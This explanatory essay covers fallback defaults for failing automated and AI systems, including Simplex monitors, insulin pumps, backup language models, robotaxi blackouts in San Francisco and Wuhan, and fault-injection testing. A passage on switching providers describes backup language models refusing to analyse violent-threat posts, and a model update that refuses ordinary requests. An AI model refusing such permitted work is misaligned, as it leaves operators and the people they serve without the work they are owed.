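In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple one stands by. Today the complex controller may be a trained model. Engineers have proved that the simple controller can keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine's state is within a certain range. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine can leave that range, regardless of the model's confidence.

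Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 4 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, slowing it by 2 metres per second every second. From top speed it needs 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.4 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to braking whenever a check finds an obstacle less than 4.4 metres ahead. If it waited until the distance was 3 metres, the robot would hit the obstacle at 2 metres per second.

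The monitor only has to check whether the brakes can still prevent a collision, regardless of whether the model is right, wrong or not responding. This is a great advantage with a large neural network, whose behaviour engineers can't fully verify. But the proof depends on its assumptions, and fails if the sensor misses the obstacle, the floor is wet, or somebody steps in front of the robot from behind a shelf. The monitor also needs to be verified, because an error there could prevent the switch to braking.

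Simplex is harder to apply to payments because no law of physics limits how much fraud gets past a simple rule, and thieves can adapt to the rule. A bank can still guarantee a maximum loss per card if the rule limits each card's total spending during an outage.

### Insulin pumps without glucose readings

Automated insulin pumps have to keep working when they lose their main source of information, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day. Stopping the pump is not a safe default, since a long interruption can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Continuing with a large dose is also unsafe because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

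Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Caregiver Guide* describes an insulin pump whose software increases, reduces or pauses insulin every five minutes, based on what it predicts the wearer's glucose will be in an hour. A fixed rule also pauses insulin whenever glucose is below 60 milligrams per decilitre.

If the Omnipod 5 insulin pump receives no glucose readings for 20 minutes, in which it would normally adjust insulin four times, the app shows that automation is "Limited". According to the FDA's review of the software, the wearer then receives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, the background supply the body needs between meals and overnight. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) still includes the Limited state.

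A fixed rule that uses the same data as the model also fails when that data is missing. The preset insulin rate works as a fallback because it doesn't depend on the glucose sensor. The rule that pauses insulin at low glucose is also simple, but it can't serve as a fallback because it needs sensor readings to detect low glucose.

The preset rate does not account for a skipped meal or an hour of exercise, so it becomes riskier the longer the gap lasts. The *OP5 Patient Glooko Brochure* (2025), a sample report for patients, shows a week in which the pump spent only about one hour in the Limited state. Such reports give patients and doctors the medical equivalent of the undecided fraction.

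The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) sets out general principles for devices that adjust treatment based on a patient's measurements. It isn't binding and makes few recommendations specific to machine learning. In one example, which closely resembles the insulin pump, a device whose sensor disconnects can continue treatment at a predetermined level while it notifies the user. The FDA recommends that the device report why it changed modes and how much of the drug it has delivered, and that nothing prevent the user from taking over. Manufacturers should also consider limits on the dose and its rate of change, record every switch to a fallback, and test the fallbacks.

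When a device returns to automatic control, the FDA wants it to prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise, a pump could deliver insulin on top of a dose it has no record of, much as a fraud model can undercount recent payments after an outage. Some devices also need a history before they start. An insulin algorithm described on the website of Innolitics, a medical software company, needs five consecutive hours of delivery data, at least two days of daily insulin totals, and valid glucose values.

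### Switching to another provider's language model

Companies that rely on a language model often have the seemingly simpler option of sending the same request to another provider. The replacement may be just as capable, but the service around it may work differently.

One problem with a backup model is that it may need a different threshold from the main model. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to estimate how likely each claim is to be valid and pays automatically when the estimate is at least 0.8. Using the main model on 1,000 past claims, the insurer would approve 800, including 20 it should have refused. Using the backup with the same threshold, it would approve 880, including 60 it should have refused, because the backup tends to give higher scores. The insurer might need a threshold of 0.93 for the backup to keep wrong approvals at 2.5% of all approvals. It can find this threshold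 only by running both models on the same claims beforehand.

If a company has tuned its instructions for one model, another may interpret them differently. "Approve if the documents are complete" might lead one model to accept a blurred receipt and another to reject it. This can happen even if the two models have similar scores on public tests.

Models also differ in what they refuse to do. Suppose a social network uses a language model to find violent threats among 10,000 posts an hour, 300 of which are threats. If the backup model refuses to analyse 30% of the threats because of their content, the service has no verdict on 90 threats an hour and, if it fails open, publishes them. An operator could easily overlook this because the overall rate of missing answers would be only 0.9%.

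The software may not detect a model's refusal. Azure OpenAI returns an error when its filter blocks a user's message, but a model can also refuse in an ordinary sentence that arrives with a success status. A program written to handle only one kind of refusal may treat the other as an answer.

Differences in format can be harder to notice. Suppose the backup reports its confidence from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. A range check will reject a score of 90, but a score of 1 is valid on both scales, so the insurer's software will treat 1% confidence as certainty and pay the claim. Requiring a fixed format, with the scale in the field name, reduces this risk. The insurer should also test the backup with obviously invalid claims, since those would produce a score of 1.

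The timeout may need to change as well. In the mathematics tests mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 used more than three times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro in its average failed attempt at the easiest problems. At 100 tokens a second, that is about 17 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini. A ten-minute timeout would let Gemini's average failed attempt finish but cut off Claude's. The difference will be smaller on simpler tasks, but an operator can't assume that a timeout chosen for one model suits another.

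A second provider can also be unavailable for the same reason as the first. Both may depend on the same cloud company, or the operator may reach both through one gateway that has failed. When a large provider goes down, its other customers may switch at the same time, and the second provider may start to refuse calls above each customer's limit. The limit on a small account may cover only a fraction of the operator's normal traffic, so the operator needs to decide in advance which cases to send.

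If two hosts offer the same model, switching hosts is usually safer than switching models. Scores and wording should change much less, although filters, error messages and limits may still differ. Switching hosts doesn't help if the fault is in the model itself, such as an update that makes it refuse ordinary requests. The operator then needs either a different model, with its own threshold, instructions, timeout and output checks, or a fixed rule for the few cases that can't wait.

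## Is it safe to stop and wait for a person?

When a robotaxi can't determine how to cross a junction, its default can be to stop and request help from a remote employee, who looks at its camera images. Unlike an insulin pump, it can usually stop without directly harming its user. But a stopped car may be in someone's way, and the traffic around it keeps changing while it waits.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

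On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this blackout, so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

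The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. City supervisors questioned Waymo about it at a March 2026 hearing covered by the local news site The Voice of San Francisco. Chinmay Jain of Waymo testified that the cars had coped fairly well at first, and that their requests overloaded the staff as the blackout lasted into the evening. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said the trouble began almost immediately. Her department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

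Waymo let cars finish their trips before it suspended the service, because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. It then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

### What "stalled" counts

Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, at least 63 of which somebody had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

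The figure of 1,500 cars is almost certainly a misreading. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. The company's data, submitted to a state regulator, list 1,593 *stoppages*, and a car that stopped at three junctions counts three times. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. That is an average of nearly two long stops per car, but the total doesn't show how many cars had none or how long each stop lasted.

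The 7,000 crossings and the 1,593 stops can also overlap, since a car that waited ten minutes at a dark traffic light and then drove on presumably counts as a successful crossing. If every long stop was at a dark light and ended in a successful crossing, as many as 23% of the crossings followed a wait of two minutes or more. The true share is probably lower, because some cars must have been stuck in traffic.

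The 63 retrievals amount to 4% of the long stops, so nearly all the cars eventually left without anyone coming to retrieve them. But three cars stopped in places where they held up an ambulance and two fire crews, so the percentage alone could make waiting look safer than it was.

Waymo was slow to release figures on the disruption. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not say how many cars had stalled. Waymo argued in a state proceeding that the number was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it has for each remote employee, or when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

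Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Around the time of the blackout, it had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. If all 70 assistants were on duty, that would be about 36 cars for each. If 70 is the whole team, working in shifts, there would be many more cars for each assistant on duty.

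### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its staff received or how fast they answered, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an operator has 40 remote assistants and each handles one request a minute.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| New requests per minute | 10 | 100 |
| Requests the staff can clear per minute | 40 | 40 |
| Requests waiting after ten minutes | none | 600 |
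| Wait for a new request at that point | none | 15 minutes |

During the blackout, 60 more requests arrive each minute than the staff can clear, so 600 are waiting after ten minutes. A new request then waits 600 / 40 = 15 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall back to 10 a minute, the staff still need 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car doesn't reach another dark traffic light. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 needs a check after every 8 minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. The fleet sends 100 requests a minute when every car is moving, so the queue grows until 480 cars are waiting and the other 320 send only 40 requests a minute. The staff can then keep up, but three-fifths of the fleet is blocking the streets, and each car waits 12 minutes for every 8 it drives.

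On ordinary days, 40 assistants would look like far too many. If cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van in one street and a burst pipe in another, and send an average of 10 requests a minute, the chance of more than 40 in a given minute is less than one in a trillion. A manager might reasonably cut the team to 20, because more than 20 requests would arrive in only about one minute in 630, and the queue would soon clear.

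That calculation depends on the cars needing help independently. In a blackout, they all have the same reason to ask at the same time, so the requests no longer average out. A year of records from ordinary days would not help the manager estimate the peak. Any human fallback behind a shared model or network has the same problem, including the European bank's fraud analysts.

### More staff or fewer questions

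Keeping up with 100 requests a minute would take 100 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. An operator could instead train other employees to help in an emergency. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should ensure backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

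Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. Jain told the supervisors that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, this would solve the problem without new staff if it removed 70 of every 100 requests.

Dropping the check adds risk if the staff sometimes stopped cars that were about to cross when they shouldn't. How much risk depends on how often the staff rejected the car's own plan, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure. If they rejected one plan in 10,000, the check was hardly worth a blocked junction, but if they rejected one in 50, removing it during a blackout, when other drivers are also confused, could be dangerous.

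The order in which staff answer requests matters too. With 600 cars in a first-come, first-served queue, a car blocking an ambulance waits 15 minutes. If the software moved that car to the front, one of the 40 assistants would be free within a couple of seconds. But somebody has to tell the operator which car is blocking the ambulance, and in San Francisco the phone line for such messages was also overloaded. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since set up a kind of triage and given the people who answer that line more training.

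Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, suspects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor queue management could make delays even longer than a shortage of staff would. He noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears the second car in a line before the first, the second car still can't move. By the time it reaches the junction, the traffic has changed and it may have to ask again. Like a retry, the second request adds load to a service that is already overloaded.

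Waymo could also have limited the problem by sending fewer cars into the blackout area. An operator can apply a circuit breaker to new trips. For example, once the average wait for an assistant exceeds two minutes, cars finish their current rides but accept no new ones in the affected area. This would have been compatible with Waymo's wish to get its riders home.

All these measures assume that cars can communicate with the operator. Smith points out that if the blackout had taken down every wireless network, the cars couldn't have received any help. They couldn't have received Waymo's new message about a regional outage either. Engineers could program a car to treat several dark traffic lights in a row as a sign of a power outage and to act on that without a message from the operator.

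### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first calls to the police at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and some passengers were reportedly stuck for nearly two hours.

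Passengers whose robotaxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road could open the doors, but this was little help with traffic passing on both sides. AP (2026) describes a car whose screen displayed a malfunction message saying staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out and left. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

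The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating and would publish the results. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article about the service's return, noted that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

A lost connection is the most common unofficial explanation for the Wuhan outage. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in one car also mentioned a "network issue". A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the lost connection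 triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it.

If the explanation is right, the cars could still detect the road and drive, and had lost only the ability to call for help. Their default action was to stop in a place where they would need that help. A human driver whose phone loses its signal on a ring road keeps going to the next exit. Zhu also said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. One passenger's car left the main carriageway after its emergency call system finally responded, which suggests that at least this car had been able to move.

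Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan the next day. China also suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Momenta then received a licence to test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). By 3 August, people could again call an Apollo Go car in three Wuhan districts (凤凰网, 2026, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*). FintecDaily describes these areas as mostly suburban roads with simple traffic.

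### When pulling over did the harm

Pulling over would have been the better default in Wuhan, but it seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her, knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

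The robotaxi correctly stopped at first, but its software had misread the collision as an impact from the side. Clearing the lane makes sense after a scrape with another car, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. This second action caused harm because the fallback relied on the same faulty picture of the crash. A fallback can work exactly as designed and still choose the wrong action if it uses the same wrong information as the system it is meant to back up.

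One remedy is to give the fallback its own source of information, such as a sensor under the car. Another is to base it on a simpler judgment. Detecting that the car has hit something is much easier than working out what it hit and where that person or object is now, so a fixed rule could keep the car still after any contact until a person has looked at the pictures.

The rule would often block a lane unnecessarily. Suppose that somebody is under the car in one of every 1,000 collisions, and that waiting for a person blocks a lane for ten minutes. The rule would then block lanes for about 167 hours for each person it saves from being dragged. Most people would accept that, although a blocked lane can also delay an ambulance or lead to another crash. They might hesitate if the wait were two hours, as it was for some passengers in Wuhan.

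Cruise lost its California permit after claims that it had misled officials about the crash by pausing the video before the part where the car dragged the woman. It never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi service.

### What makes a stop safe

A *minimal risk condition* is the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish a trip. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars, used to define it as a "low-risk operating condition". *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the department's new rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

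A car parked in a side street fits the new wording, but so, arguably, does one stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, since it is also stable and stationary. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definition should set a minimum level of safety that a stop must reach before it counts. On the scale engineers use to rate driving automation, a Level 4 car is supposed to manage without a human driver to take over. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, and waits for remote help, Smith thinks the more accurate label is arguably Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback.

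The safety of a stop depends on the place, on how the car gets there, and on how long it stays:

risk of a stop = risk of reaching the place + risk per minute there × minutes until the car leaves

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stopping in the lane is easy and causes only 0.1 crashes per 10,000 attempts, but each minute there adds 1 crash per 10,000 stops. Pulling over is harder and causes 1 crash per 10,000 attempts, but each minute at the roadside adds only 0.01 crashes per 10,000 stops.

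| Time until the car leaves | Crashes per 10,000 stops in the lane | Crashes per 10,000 stops at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 15 minutes | 15.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 hours | 120.1 | 2.2 |

Stopping in the lane is safer than pulling over if help comes within about 55 seconds. An operator whose staff normally answer in 30 seconds could reasonably make stopping the default and test it for years without finding a problem. When a blackout raises the wait to 15 minutes, stopping becomes about 13 times as dangerous as pulling over.

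A request to a person therefore needs a timeout, just like a call to a model. With these numbers, a car that has received no reply for a minute should stop waiting and pull over. At a dark traffic light, it might do better to cross carefully, as it would at any four-way stop. Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't mention such a limit.

The comparison changes again if the car's perception is unreliable. Suppose pulling over in that state leads to a crash 100 times in 10,000. Staying in the lane is then safer for waits of up to about 100 minutes. Cruise's car had unreliable perception after the collision, but its software had no indication of the problem. The cars in Wuhan probably still had reliable perception. A single rule such as "always stop" or "always pull over" would have failed in one of the two cities, so the car needs to detect which of its parts still work.

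The formula leaves out harm to people who aren't involved in a crash, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. It also treats each car separately. One car at the roadside hardly matters, but a hundred may not all find room there, and those that do may block a tow truck.

A car also needs working equipment to carry out the stop. In October 2021, a test vehicle from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the State Assembly's paper, a diagnostic function had wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location, which shut down the automated driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. At 30 mph, a car covers about 34 metres in that time. Turning off the driving software on a moving car is a different default from stopping the car. A small independent controller that can hold the lane and brake would at least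 bring the car to rest.

### The rules that followed

California adopted new rules for self-driving cars on 28 April 2026, after a revision that began long before the blackout. Manufacturers must describe how a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it will come to a controlled stop if it can't reach one. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car. The California DMV's order adopting the rules applies the requirements for remote staff to cars in regular service as well as to test cars.

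Other provisions deal directly with what went wrong on 20 December. An operator must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the operator then has two minutes to order its cars out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second limit covers calls from officials but not requests from the cars, so an operator with a well-staffed phone line could meet it while hundreds of cars waited for an assistant.

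Operators must now also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars stopped at the same time. But the definition covers only a car that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, either in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for an assistant's approval and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to qualify. Of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco, perhaps only the 63 or so that ended in a retrieval would have appeared in these reports. An earlier draft used "manual intervention", which might have covered more of them.

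In the summer of 2026, China approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that a car must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. If the person in a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the car must carry out a "minimum-risk maneuver", a predefined sequence that brings it to the safest state possible. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the version submitted for approval in June also required cars to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own onboard systems. This clause would rule out the behaviour that commentators suspect in Wuhan if the final text keeps it, but China Daily's summary doesn't mention it.

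The US government is at an earlier stage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plans to ask for public comments on which driving skills a self-driving car must demonstrate, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, objected in particular to cars that get in the way of first responders. He said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

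California's emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Three days later, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the Independence Day fireworks in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The incident shows that a car's battery can limit how long it can wait, and that many cars in the same jam may run out of power on the same evening. It doesn't test Waymo's remedy for dark traffic lights, because the cause was congestion. Mayor Daniel Lurie has since asked the state for standards that cover major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi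 rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

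## How can an operator show that the default will work?

Waymo's requests for human confirmation worked in small power outages but broke down in a large one. Amazon had a similar experience with a fallback in an outage in about 2001. AWS engineer Jacob Gabrielson (2019) uses that outage in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* to explain why Amazon almost never relies on fallbacks.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

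Amazon's website had begun to show a shipping speed for every product, sometimes for 25 or more on one page. The supply chain database that held this information couldn't answer so many queries, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This fallback worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the pages would only have lacked shipping speeds.

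Gabrielson argues that fallbacks are hard to test. The outage he describes required many caches to fail together, so breaking one cache in a test would have revealed nothing. Fallbacks also run so rarely that a bug can go unnoticed for years, until the engineers have forgotten how the code works. A fallback can itself fail, and it can add load to a system that is already in trouble. He adds that a fallback is usually worse than the normal service in some way, or the company would use it all the time. Customers therefore get the worse version just when other things are going wrong.

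He prefers to make the main path more reliable, return an error and let the caller retry, or deliver data before anyone needs it. For example, AWS sends login credentials to its customers' virtual machines. These credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short break in delivery does no harm.

Returning an error doesn't remove the need for a default in a decision service. If the issuer's software returns an error for the €60 payment, Stripe or Airwallex still has to approve or refuse it. DoorDash recommends fallbacks because retries and healthy copies of a service can't help when the communication link itself is down. But Amazon's fallback made its outage worse, so DoorDash goes too far when it says that a fallback path ensures success whatever happens to the main one.

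Gabrielson accepts that some systems need a fallback, and advises running it in production as often as possible. A service might compute both the primary and the fallback answer for every request and choose between them at random. He would then call the second path "failover" instead of "fallback", because it is in constant use.

### Practising on a share of traffic

Choosing at random between two equally good servers does no harm, but a fallback model usually makes more mistakes than the main one. Suppose the European bank sends a random 1% of its payments to a fallback that misses half the frauds and refuses 2% of good payments. The fallback would handle 42,000 payments a day, about 34 of them fraudulent. Each day it would miss 11 more frauds than the main model and refuse about 830 more good payments. At 0.1% of traffic, it would miss about one extra fraud and refuse about 83 extra good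 payments a day.

The bank can also run the fallback in the background on every payment without acting on its scores. This shows whether the fallback is running and how often it disagrees with the main model, without affecting customers. It doesn't test the code that switches from one model to the other, so the bank still needs to switch a small share of live decisions to the fallback.

Sending a small share of traffic to the fallback can't show whether it will cope with all of it. Amazon's database would probably have managed if only one web server in a hundred had bypassed its cache. The bank could switch all its payments to the fallback for one minute in a quiet hour, with an engineer ready to switch back. To test whether the fallback could handle a busy hour, the bank could replay recorded peak traffic to it in the background.

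A default of refusing everything is harder to practise, because a bank should not decline random customers' purchases as an exercise. It can instead have staff make small purchases with their own cards and confirm that the refusals reach the shop.

### Error handling that nobody has run

The code that applies a default is error-handling code, which developers often neglect. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen severe failures in five widely used data storage or processing systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access.

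In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Incorrect error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

| Cause of the catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| Trivial mistakes in error handling, such as code that only logs the error | 35% |
| Other mistakes that any test of the error-handling code would have exposed | 23% |
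| More complex mistakes in error handling | 34% |
| Causes other than error handling | 8% |

In one case, a developer had left the comment "TODO" where the error handling should have been, and a rare restart took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Testers wouldn't have needed a cluster of that size to find such faults, since 98% of all the failures could occur on three machines or fewer.

The study doesn't measure how often error handling fails, because errors that software handled correctly never became failure reports. It also covers data systems, not decision services, and 48 cases are few enough that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. But the commonest mistake that Yuan and colleagues found is easy to make around a model:

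```
score = 0
try:
    score = call_model(payment)
on any error:
    log("model call failed")

if score > threshold: refuse(payment)
else: approve(payment)
```

When the model is down, the score stays at zero and every payment clears. The developer may never have thought about failing open. A single test that makes the model call fail would expose this default. A reviewer could also find it by looking for error handlers that only write to a log.

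### Causing failures on purpose

*What is Service-level Fault Injection Testing?* (Meiklejohn, 2021) describes a form of fault injection that developers use while still writing the software. Meiklejohn's tool, Filibuster, reruns a company's existing tests while calls between services fail in various ways.

Suppose a test expects the €60 payment to clear. Filibuster makes the model call fail, the service declines the payment, and the test fails. The developer then has to decide whether declining is correct and write the answer into the test. *Resilient Microservices without the Chaos* (Meiklejohn, 2022) points out that often nobody knows what an application should do during a failure, so prompting this decision is a large part of the method's value. The tool can't supply the answer, so the developer has to compare the harms of the possible actions.

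The number of tests grows quickly. *Distributed Execution Indexing* (2022) explains that developers otherwise have to write a separate test and a simulated failure for each possible fault. If a payment requires three calls, to the spending history, the device record and the model, and each call can fail in four ways, there are 12 single failures. Including combinations of failures brings the total to 5³ − 1 = 124 cases. Meiklejohn reports that Filibuster can skip more than 70% of the test runs as redundant in applications with a suitable structure.

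Filibuster found every bug in a set of sample applications, but Meiklejohn had built those applications to contain them. *Can My Microservice Tolerate an Unreliable Database?* (2024) gives better evidence from a large US food delivery service, where injected database faults reproduced conditions that had caused real outages, though reproducing a known outage is easier than finding an unknown one. *FastFI* (2026) notes that earlier research offers limited guidance on how to make the calls more robust once a weakness is found.

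For the bank's fraud check, with its 200-millisecond timeout, an engineer could inject these faults:

| Injected fault | What the test should confirm |
|---|---|
| Delay each answer to 300 milliseconds | The default applies at 200, and the late answer triggers no second action |
| Drop the connection | The breaker opens after the expected number of failures, and retries stay within their budget |
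| Return 1.7, or a sentence | The service treats the reply as a failure |
| Set the count of recent payments to zero | A check on the inputs raises an alarm |
| Return 0.03 for every payment | The output-based breaker trips |

The stuck counter and the constant score produce no error message, so a tool that simulates only errors won't cover them. The constant score also needs a long test, because a breaker that trips after five minutes without a flag won't react to a test of 20 payments. The bank could replay stored payments at their normal speed instead.

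Some tests should make only a portion of calls fail. Failing 30% of calls, for instance, shows whether a breaker also blocks the 70% that would have succeeded. The engineer should also delay the main model and the fallback together, because the time spent on a fallback can push the whole reply past an outer timeout. Meiklejohn lists this among the common faults in such designs, along with releases that accidentally disable a breaker. The tests therefore need to run on every release. People also need practice, as in Cloudflare's drill with its emergency tools.

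### What to measure

Tests show how the default behaves under faults that somebody thought of. Measurements from the live service can reveal the others.

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Undecided fraction, overall and by group of people affected | Whether the default falls mainly on certain people |
| Reason for each missing answer, and the action taken | Whether the service did what the operator chose |
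| Outcomes of the defaulted cases | How much harm the default does |
| Number of breaker trips | Whether the breaker reacts to noise |
| Total time on the default, and the longest unbroken spell | Whether a default meant for minutes is running for hours |

An overall figure can hide a badly affected group. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a month. Of these, 98,000 have ordinary documents and 0.6% of them time out, while 2,000 have long foreign documents and 20% of them time out. The overall undecided fraction is only about 1%, but one in five applicants with long foreign documents gets the default.

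Small groups also produce false alarms. If 1% of all applications time out at random, a group of 50 applicants has about a 9% chance of two or more timeouts, which is a timeout rate of at least 4%. Among 100 such groups, about nine would by chance look badly treated. The lender should combine several months of data before it draws conclusions about a small group.

Reports on a circuit breaker are more useful when they include both the number of trips and the total time open. A breaker that opens 100 times for 30 seconds each spends as long open as one that opens once for 50 minutes, but the repeated trips suggest a badly chosen threshold and the single long one suggests an outage.

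An undecided fraction of zero may only mean that recording has stopped. The operator can check by regularly sending a test case that is certain to time out and confirming that the count of undecided cases goes up.

### Scoring the defaulted cases later

To calculate the harm from the whole service, the operator needs the harm rate of the default, which it can often estimate once the model is back. Suppose the European bank let 29,000 payments through during a ten-minute outage. It later runs the model on the stored data, and the model flags 80 of the payments, when about 27 would be normal.

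Some of the 80 flags are false alarms, and the model misses some frauds. If the model flags a share *f* of honest payments and catches a share *c* of frauds, then

frauds = (flags − *f* × payments) / (*c* − *f*)

At this bank, *c* is 83% and *f* is about 0.027%, so about 8 of the 80 flags are false alarms and the estimate is (80 − 8) / 0.83, or about 87 frauds. That is 0.3% of the payments, nearly four times the usual share. A working model would have missed about 15 of these frauds, so failing open let through about 72 more.

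The estimate assumes that the model classifies these payments as accurately as others. If thieves used a new trick during the outage, the estimate will be too low. The operator can check it against customers' complaints over the following weeks.

When each check takes a lot of work, as when a person has to read a chatbot's answers, the operator can check a random sample, though it can easily miss rare harm. If reviewers read 3,000 of a million unfiltered answers and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%, which allows for up to about 1,000 harmful answers. It is better to run the filter on all million answers once it is working again, have people read the ones it flags, and use the random sample to look for harm the filter misses.

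### When the model comes back

Held cases can overload a model that has just recovered. Suppose an insurer receives 40 claims a minute and its model can judge 50. After a three-hour outage, 7,200 claims are waiting. The model has room for only 10 extra claims a minute, so clearing the backlog takes 12 hours:

time to clear = held cases / (capacity − new cases per unit of time)

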